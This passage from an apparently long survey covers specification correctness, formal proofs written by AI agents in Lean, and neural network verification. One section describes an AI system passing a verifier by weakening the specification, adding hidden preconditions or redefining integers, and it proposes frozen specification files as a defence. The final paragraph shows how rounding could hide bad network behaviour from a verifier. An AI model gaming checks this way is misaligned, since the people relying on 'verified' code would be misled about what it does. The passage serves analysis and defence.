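In some cases a proof can replace the sampling. Suppose an administrator rewrites a rule that lets readers and editors open a task list, and accidentally leaves out the editors. Cedar's developers built a tool that translates both sets of rules into formulas and uses a solver to look for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. Here the solver would find a request from an editor. If the two sets never differ, the solver proves that they are equivalent for every possible request. Cedar's designers limited the language so that software can always determine whether two sets of rules are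 equivalent, which is not true of specifications in general.

When the old and new rules differ, the administrator sees a specific case and can decide which answer is right. Judging one case is easier than reading two sets of rules, which is also why TiCoder's users do well with single tests. When the old and new rules agree, the proof lets people trust the new rules as much as they trusted the old ones.

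Zeng and colleagues use a similar proof to compare a specification with the program written for it. Ordinary verification proves that the specification allows every result the program returns. They also check that the specification allows no other result for the same input. In one example, the program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. The program passes ordinary verification. For the second check, Dafny takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition and tries to prove that it equals the program's result. When a = 3 and b = 5, the value 4 satisfies the postcondition but the program returns 5, so the check fails and exposes the missing clause about b.

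This check needs no examples of right answers, but it fails specifications that deliberately leave a choice open, like the repaired contract for common elements, which allows either 4, 5 or 5, 4. It also can't show that the program and the specification are right, only that they match. If a program returned the smaller number and its specification required exactly that, the pair would pass even if the user wanted something else. Zeng and colleagues therefore follow the check with a translation into English for the user to confirm.

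### Expected consequences

A specification that captures what was intended should imply the properties people expect. For example, sorting a teacher's list of marks should not change the number of marks. A programmer can use a proof assistant to try to prove this from the specification. The proof would fail if the specification required only increasing order, because an empty list would satisfy it regardless of how many marks the original had.

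According to AWS's public documentation for its authorization engine, a rule denying a request overrides any rule allowing it. Chakarov and colleagues proved that their specification implies this, along with 51 other statements they expected to be true. For Cedar, Disselkoen and colleagues proved the equivalent theorem, that one matching "forbid" rule is enough to refuse a request, and also that the order of the rules makes no difference. Such statements are useful because they are short, and a customer who would never read the whole specification can say whether they expect "deny overrides allow".

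A failed proof may mean that the specification is too weak, that the expectation was mistaken, or only that nobody has found the proof yet. A successful proof can still leave errors in the specification undetected. The teacher's list has the same length whether the highest mark comes first or last, so proving the theorem about length would not reveal that the order is wrong.

A specification can also be so strong that no output meets it, and then every statement about its outputs is vacuously true. The sorting specification that required each item to be less than the next allows no output for the list 3, 1, 3, so one could prove both that the output has three items and that it has a hundred. Checking that the specification accepts at least one known right answer exposes the problem. Cedar's model avoids the problem because it is a program that always produces an answer.

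### Programs that rely on the specification

Consequences become more demanding when they are what another program needs. Suppose a second programmer writes a program that finds the highest mark by sorting the list and taking the last item. To prove this program correct, the programmer may assume only what the sorting specification guarantees. The table shows where each kind of mistake would come to light:

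| Sorting specification | Proof of the sorting program | Proof of the highest-mark program |
|---|---|---|
| Requires only increasing order | succeeds | fails, because the last item may not be one of the marks |
| Requires each item to be less than the next, and the same items | fails for lists with repeated marks | succeeds |
| Requires increasing order and the same items | succeeds | succeeds, if the list is not empty |

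Proving both the program that implements a specification and the program that relies on it can reveal errors in the specification. If the specification is too weak, the program that relies on it is hard to prove correct, and if it is too strong, the implementation is hard to prove correct. A proof covering both WPA2's handshake and its encryption would have exposed the flaw in this way.

Cedar contains something close to a program of this kind. If a rule has a typing mistake, such as "pwner" for "owner", Cedar cannot evaluate the rule and ignores it, which could be dangerous if the rule was meant to forbid something. Cedar's validator checks rules in advance, and the developers proved in Lean that a rule it accepts will never cause an error of this sort. The proof had to connect the model of the validator with the model of the part that evaluates rules. The developers found three bugs in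 the validator while attempting this proof, and a fourth, which could have made the validator run forever, while proving that it always stops.

Such proofs take a lot of work. The Lean model of the validator has 532 lines, and the proofs about it have 4,686. Another limitation is that a program that relies on a specification tests only the guarantees it uses. The highest-mark program relies on the highest mark coming last, so it would fit the programmer's specification even though the teacher wanted the opposite order.

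### Partial evidence

Each of these methods compares the specification with something else that people produced from the same intent, and which is also incomplete. Whether a method reveals the mistake about the teacher's marks depends on whether her wish reached the other side of the comparison:

| Other side of the comparison | When it would reveal that the teacher wants the highest mark first |
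|---|---|
| Worked examples | She supplies one with at least two different marks |
| Answers to questions | At least one candidate program puts the highest first, and she answers correctly |
| The words of the request | She mentioned the order |
| A second program or specification | Its author understood her when the first programmer did not |
| Expected consequences, or a program that relies on the specification | Somebody thought to require that the first mark is the highest |

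Lahiri (2026) writes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, which makes the user's time the scarce resource. Automatic checks can save some of that time by finding contradictions and omissions before anyone asks the user a question. Several methods help most when their evidence comes from different sources. If one person or one AI model writes the specification, the tests and the second program, a single misreading of the request can make all three agree on the wrong behavior.

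## What changes when AI writes the specification, program and proof?

For most of the history of proof assistants, people spent far more effort on proofs than on the statements they were proving. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing much longer proofs in days. A proof assistant can check such a proof without anyone reading it, but people still have to decide whether it proves what they intended. The change is easiest to see in mathematics, where many statements are short and experts already agree on what they mean.

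### A proof of 13 million lines

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude, formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the mathematics was not new.

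They worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which divides a proof into units. Each unit contains one theorem, whose proof may assume certain other theorems, even if nobody has proved them yet. An agent can therefore work on one theorem without reading the proofs of the others, much as Hoare's rule of composition joins two commands using only the assertions around them. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

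The agents also wrote the intermediate statements, and some of these were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, but they made mistakes too. On the last evening, an agent realized that it had wrongly approved a lemma by cancelling a factor from both sides of an equation where cancelling is not allowed. The same mistake on a 12-hour clock would make 1 equal 7, since doubling either one gives 2.

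A false intermediate statement wastes time, but it can't get into the finished proof if the kernel is sound, because every theorem there needs its own proof. A bad definition is more dangerous, since it can make a theorem true but less meaningful than its name suggests. The project protects the final theorem by using it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That statement doesn't use any of the agents' definitions, so a mistake in them can't weaken it.

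A tool called comparator then checked the result against a reference file that contains the intended statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator confirms that the proved theorem has exactly this statement, checks which axioms the proof uses, and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. The joke proof that redefined powers would fail, because the reference file would use the ordinary definition. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reports on his blog (Xena's *FLT*, 2026) that he also compiled the code and ran comparator.

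The theorems inside the proof have no such protection. Several have the names of famous results, such as Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem, but cover only the cases used in the proof. According to the project's documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Anyone who wants to reuse one has to read its statement first.

### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

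In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard proposes four questions about any such claim, particularly when AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but people still have to set up the checks properly. The Lean community's guidelines *Did you prove it?* tell users to make sure that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors if Lean never checks that file.

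Only someone who understands the mathematics can answer the first question. Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all whole numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as properly written.

Nobody could complete a proof of that statement, so trying to prove it would reveal the mistake. A proof attempt would not reveal a mistake that makes the theorem easier. If someone had added the condition that n is a multiple of 4, for instance, the proof would need only the case n = 4, which Fermat proved. An AI system asked to prove this version would succeed quickly, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

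Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covers the main result.

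Some statements are also very long. Fermat's Last Theorem needs one line because Mathlib already defines everything in it. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that Mathlib lacks. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. These include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which do not belong to any regular family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

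He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. For this theorem, a successful proof is good evidence that no definition is too narrow. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. But the proof is poor evidence that no definition is too broad, because covering too much makes completeness easier to prove. In the extreme case, if one entry described every finite group, the list would be trivially complete.

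### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid obeying them can start at rest and reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI says that a system of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that another model took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

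The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and its official description lists four statements, A to D. Proving any one of them would settle the problem. A and B say that if a fluid's motion starts smooth and no outside force acts on it, the motion stays smooth forever. C and D say that for some smooth start and some smooth outside force, the smooth motion cannot continue forever. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, and B and D concern one whose motion repeats from place to place. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

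The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a proof that uses an outside force fits the prize problem. It does fit the wording of statement C, provided the force is smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the prize problem as allowing a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told the magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

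If a formal version of statement C left out the requirement that the force be smooth, a proof of it might establish much less than the prize requires. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make a fluid break down by combining infinitely many layers of motion, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize. Someone comparing the Lean statement with the official one has to check the smoothness condition and several others, such as the fluid's viscosity, starting state and energy.

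The official statements A and C could both be true, because a fluid might break down under a carefully chosen force and still stay smooth when no force acts on it. Someone who wants to know whether a fluid can break down by itself therefore won't learn the answer from a proof of C, even if the Lean statement matches the prize problem exactly.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*, the Clay Institute requires a solution to be published in a qualifying outlet, to have been in print for at least two years, and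 to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Clay Institute's problems, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. Zeta equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, which are complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½.

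On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean in place of a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, using Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | Evidence |
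|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

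Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. Such a proof provides assurance that a second checker alone does not. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, but July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two versions.

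Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version, also written with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the originals and that by 26 November it had passed all his checks, including those by six kernels. Because the statements were the same, nobody had to check again whether they expressed the Riemann hypothesis correctly.

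Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing an explanation with the help of AI. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims in classical language, but it doesn't prove any of them outright. On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

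Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day, although it is hundreds of times longer than the unread proof that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined in 1979. They could do so because they had long agreed on the statement being proved. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* points out that the statement fits on one line, was already in the library, and was written by someone other than the person who proved it.

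### Programs rarely have an agreed statement

Most programs have none of the three advantages. No library contains the specification of a company's payroll system, and somebody usually writes it for that program alone. The specification may also be thousands of lines long. Even Cedar's deliberately simple Lean model is roughly a third as long as the definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification theorem.

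Even a short specification can cover less than it appears to. The theorem that lean-zip's decompression returns the original data is easy to understand, but by itself it would also hold for a program that copies the file unchanged. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other software.

A short theorem with a long proof may give the impression that the agents have covered everything important. Readers of OpenAI's mathematics papers can compare the Lean theorem with the paper's main theorem, but someone checking a theorem about a program may have only a few sentences in a request to compare it with.

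### When one system can change all three

Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a verified program that searches a sorted list. The system writes a specification, the binary search from the earlier example, and a proof. The verifier rejects the proof because low + high may overflow when the list is very long. The system can now make any of these changes:

| Change | Does the verifier accept the result? | What happens with a list of 1.5 billion items? |
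|---|---|---|
| Calculate the middle as low + (high − low) / 2 | yes | The search works |
| Add the precondition that the list has at most 1,073,741,824 items | yes | If unverified code calls the search, it may crash |
| Treat the program's integers as unlimited in the proof | yes | The search may crash, although the proof says it can't |
| Answer "not found" for long lists, and remove the clause that requires this answer to be true | yes | Users may hear that an item is missing when it is there |

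The precondition in the second row is enough because both positions are then at most 1,073,741,823, so their sum stays just below Java's limit of 2,147,483,647.

Only the first change repairs the program, while the others alter what the proof is about. If the developers trained the system only to get proofs accepted, all four changes would earn the same reward, and in a large program the last three might take much less work than the first. Each of these proofs would be valid, so the system would not need to exploit a fault in the kernel.

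The second change might be reasonable, since the precondition does no harm if nobody will ever search a list of more than a billion items. But that depends on how people will use the program, so the system should disclose the precondition and let the person who requested the program decide.

The mathematicians' procedure offers a defence. Before the work begins, somebody can put the specification in a separate file that the AI system cannot edit, so the system has to ask for any new precondition it needs. Afterwards, a tool such as comparator can confirm that the system proved this specification using only permitted axioms. Comparator could do this directly for a program written in Lean, because a claim that such a program is correct is an ordinary theorem.

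The separate file must also contain the definitions that give the specification its meaning, including how the program's integers behave. Otherwise the system could still make the third change by keeping the specification's wording and redefining "integer". The joke proof redefined powers in the same way. Comparator's reference file for Fermat's Last Theorem avoids the problem because it takes every definition from Mathlib.

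Freezing a specification stops a system from weakening it, but doesn't show that it was right to begin with. If the AI also wrote the frozen version and nobody read it carefully, comparing the current specification with that version shows only that it hasn't changed, and any mistake in the original goes undetected.

### Using cheap proofs to check specifications

Faster proof-writing can also help people find mistakes in specifications. Many of the checks in the previous section took a lot of work because they needed proofs. If an AI system can write such proofs in an afternoon, a team can test far more consequences of a specification. The team can also ask for two separately written specifications and a proof that they agree.

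A person might ask the system to prove this sentence about the search program: "If the item is in the list, the program finds it, whatever the length of the list." The system can prove it after the first change in the table, but not after the second or the fourth. After the third, the proof would still succeed, because it would rely on the same false assumption about the machine's integers. To find that mistake, somebody has to check the proof's assumptions or run the program on a long enough list.

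Somebody still has to think of the sentence, and an AI system that misunderstood the request may suggest only sentences that reflect the same misunderstanding. The agents in the Fermat project had a similar weakness. One agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, and a second agent found the error by calculating that case. The second check helped because it used a different method and because the agents could settle the disagreement by mathematics alone, which isn't possible when the question is whether a teacher wants the highest mark first.

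### How well AI writes specifications

This difference also affects how AI systems improve. A system can try a thousand proofs and keep one that the kernel accepts, and developers can train it on the kernel's results. But no software can pick out the specification the user meant from a thousand candidates. A specification that is easy to satisfy also makes the program and proof easier to write, so training on successful proofs alone would tend to favour weak specifications.

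Benchmarks avoid the problem by having people decide the right specification in advance. Verina, which Zhe Ye and colleagues published in 2025, contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a reference specification and tests. It counts a model's specification as correct if it agrees with the reference, and it checks that agreement largely by testing. With one attempt per task, the best model at the time wrote a correct specification for about half the tasks and a correct proof for fewer than one in twenty.

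Proofs were much harder in that comparison. The formalizations of 2026 suggest that models have since improved greatly at proofs, though Verina's figures come from programming tasks and older models, so the results are not directly comparable. Improvement at specifications is harder to measure because the tests may miss a gap in a model's specification and the reference specification may be wrong, as some were in the Dafny collection that Lahiri used.

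A benchmark task also comes with a description edited to have one right answer. The request to "remove duplicates" would make a poor benchmark task because it has two reasonable specifications. In ordinary work, noticing that a request is ambiguous and asking what was meant may be more important than formalizing one meaning correctly. A score for agreement with a single reference specification doesn't measure this.

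### Will verification become routine?

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that proofs suit language models because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. He expected the difficulty to move to defining the specification, which he considered much easier than writing a proof by hand.

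In slides on AI-written proofs, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon solved a problem for which Erdős had offered $1,000, with ChatGPT writing the Lean proof. He argues that without a verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. The same reasoning applies to programs. As AI writes more code than people can review, a checked proof gives them a reason to rely on the code that does not depend on trusting the AI.

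Lahiri shares the hope that AI will make verified code common, but he regards the step from intent to specification as the bottleneck. He and Kleppmann agree that this is where the remaining work lies, but they differ about how much of it there is. Kleppmann compares it with the work of writing proofs, and a specification of a few pages certainly takes little effort next to 20 work-years of proof. Lahiri is concerned with ordinary users, who may be unable to read even one page of a specification. Who is closer to the truth probably depends on the program. Experts can agree once on a specification for a compression library or a sorting routine, and many people can reuse it, as mathematicians do with Mathlib. But each organization has to work out for itself what it wants from a payroll system or a shop's discount rules.

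Reusing specifications would help most where the same requirement recurs. A library of reviewed specifications for sorting, searching, encryption and common file formats would let an AI system prove its program against a specification that other people wrote and many had examined. The system could still choose the wrong one, but a user can check a choice between a few named options more easily than a page of new formulas.

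The word "verified" could also mislead people more often once any program can have a proof. When proofs took a lot of work, a verified program usually had a team of specialists behind it who had spent years on its specification. A program that an AI system proves overnight gets the same label without those years of work. A human reviewer might see the label and skip the trial run that would have exposed a bad specification, just as the experimenter feared that the agent testing lean-zip would give up early.

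AI that can write proofs with little human effort weakens one old objection, that a small change to a program may require a new proof. When the Fermat project moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs, according to Claude's assessment in Anthropic's account. Few human teams would have wanted to do that work. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem had not changed, though, so the agents had a clear goal for each repair. By contrast, when a payroll rule changes, somebody first has to decide what the new specification should say about employees who were halfway through a month.

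## How is a neural network verified against a specification?

AI systems can now write programs and prove them correct, but the systems themselves are mostly neural networks, which nobody writes line by line. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which get their values from training on data. The program that runs the network is short because it only repeats a few arithmetic operations. The same program could advise a pilot or recognize traffic signs, depending on the weights.

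A reader of Hoare's division program can see why each command is there and use that to find the invariant, but can't see the purpose of a line in a neural network that multiplies one value by 0.3172 and another by −1.084. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) says that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible because people cannot understand their structure. Verification therefore depends on software that works directly from the weights.

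### Properties as formulas

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. Many networks use ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

A network property consists of an input region and a condition on the output. It works like a Hoare triple, with the region as the precondition and the condition as the postcondition. Most networks that people verify contain no loops, so they always terminate and the proofs need no loop invariants.

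The most common property is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. A classifier calculates a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose it gives the answer c for the image x*, and let fₖ(x) be the score of answer k for the image x. Local robustness at distance ε is then:

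For every x, if |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f_c(x) > fₖ(x) for every k other than c.

Each xᵢ is one input number, such as the amount of red in one pixel. If these numbers run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each may change by up to one step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits, so nobody can test them all.

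A verifier can prove the formula by showing that f_c(x) − fₖ(x) stays above 0 throughout the region. Many other properties also reduce to finding the largest or smallest value that an output can take.

### One small network, three methods

Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. How large can y be?

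**Interval arithmetic** calculates a range for each value in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. h2 has the same range, so y is at most 4. In Hoare's terms, the assertion between the two layers is "0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2". This assertion is true, but it omits the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both be 2, since h1 is 2 only if x2 is 1, and h2 is 2 only if x2 is −1.

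**Linear relaxation** keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent graph of ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than z/2 + 1, because the two agree at −2 and 2 and the line is higher in between. Therefore:

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Adding these cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so y is at most 3. The bound is still too high because the line is above the true graph. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the line allows each unit to be 1.5, but each unit's actual value is 1.

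**Splitting into cases** removes this error. A ReLU unit is active if its total is at least 0, and then it passes the total on. Otherwise it is inactive and gives 0. In each combination of cases, y is a simple sum:

| h1 | h2 | y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
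| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y is at most 2, and it reaches 2 when x1 = 1. The three methods can therefore settle different claims:

| Claim | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 4 | proved | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 3 | undecided | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 2 | undecided | undecided | proved |
| y ≤ 1 | undecided | undecided | refuted by x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |

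All three methods are sound, but only splitting is complete. When interval arithmetic or linear relaxation fails to prove a claim, the claim may be false or the bound may be too loose.

Splitting can take a lot of computation because each additional unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units, there can be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Dijkstra faced the same growth in programs with many "if" commands, and he avoided it by working out what each command achieves. Usually nobody knows of a useful statement to make about what a learned unit achieves. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

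However, many units need no splitting, especially when the input region is small. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, neither total can be negative. Both units are then active throughout the region, so y = 2·x1.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs describe the speeds and relative position of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest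 score. Engineers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot cover every combination of distance, angle and speed.

Like the solvers behind Dafny, Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats a ReLU unit's total input z and its output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the rule that the output equals max(0, z). Reluplex repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs to that unit. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

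| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, out of time for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| The other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
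| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| The aircraft are far apart in height | The advice is never a strong turn | Out of time for the 1 network tested |

The counterexamples behind the 35 refutations showed that the specification was too strong, so not every refutation led to a repair. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable.

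The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days in total, an average of 2.7 hours each. On eight simpler properties, with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### Bound propagation with branching

The leading verifiers now combine linear relaxation with splitting. They first try to prove the property with linear bounds, a method called bound propagation. If the bounds are too loose, they split one unit into two cases, calculate new bounds for each, and continue only with the cases that remain undecided.

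To prove y ≤ 2 for the small network, such a verifier might split h1 first. If h1 is inactive, then y equals h2, and the straight-line bound of (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 is at most 2, so that case needs no further splitting. If h1 is active, the bound is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which can reach 3, so the verifier splits h2 as well. This leaves three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

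The CROWN family of methods, which began in 2018, follows this approach. α-CROWN improves on the original method by adjusting the lines to tighten the bound. For a lower bound on max(0, z), any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 is valid. In the small network, choosing a = 0 for both units gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Choosing a = 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1, which allows y to be −2. Another improvement, β-CROWN, calculates the bound using the condition that defines each case, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors.

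Some verifiers split the input region instead of the units. This works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but an image has thousands.

### The 2026 competition

The developers of these verifiers compare them in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 tasks (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

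| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within a range, or moves in the right direction when the inputs change | 62 of 62 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
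| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | The answer survives small changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying small images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu tasks since Reluplex. Three verifiers solved all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, though on newer hardware. Branching contributed a lot to this result. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bound propagation without branching, found only 54 of the 139 proofs.

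The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, which makes straight-line bounds looser. α,β-CROWN's team proposed the transformer tasks and left out those that an older version of CROWN could easily prove. Developers could also tune their verifiers for each set of tasks. The 94% therefore doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a network from ordinary use.

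Training a network to be provably robust can also reduce its accuracy. In one set of 60 tasks, which used networks that researchers had trained to be easy to prove robust, α,β-CROWN solved 38. One of these networks sorts small images into ten categories. It classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly, but it is both correct and provably robust at ε = 8/255 on only 35%.

Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave at least one wrong answer. Each wrong answer lost a verifier 150 points, while a right one earned 10. Agate had 955 wrong answers, largely because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure how many false properties the verifiers claimed to have proved.

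A counterexample is much easier to check than a claimed proof. The organizers run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. They accept a claimed proof unless another verifier finds a counterexample. On the transformer tasks, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other verifier proved more than 123. The task-setters had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so they warned that these tasks may not expose an unsound verifier.

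Two sets of tasks address this problem. One contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The other contains logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks. SuperSimple got 14 of the 100 puzzles wrong. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that separate software can check, as proof assistants do.

The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 tasks without a recorded error, which is good evidence that it works well on such tasks, but Vibecheck itself has not been proved correct.

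### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's values as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision and round the results. Such a proof therefore relies on the unproven assumption that rounding doesn't change the answer.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give two examples of how rounding depends on the machine. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Computers that do many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

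An attacker could use this to hide bad behaviour. Suppose the attacker adds 10·d to the output of the small network, where d = 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴), which is 0 in exact arithmetic. A verifier working in double precision finds that d is 0 and proves that y is at most 2. But on a machine that calculates from left to right in single precision, d is 1 and y can be 12.

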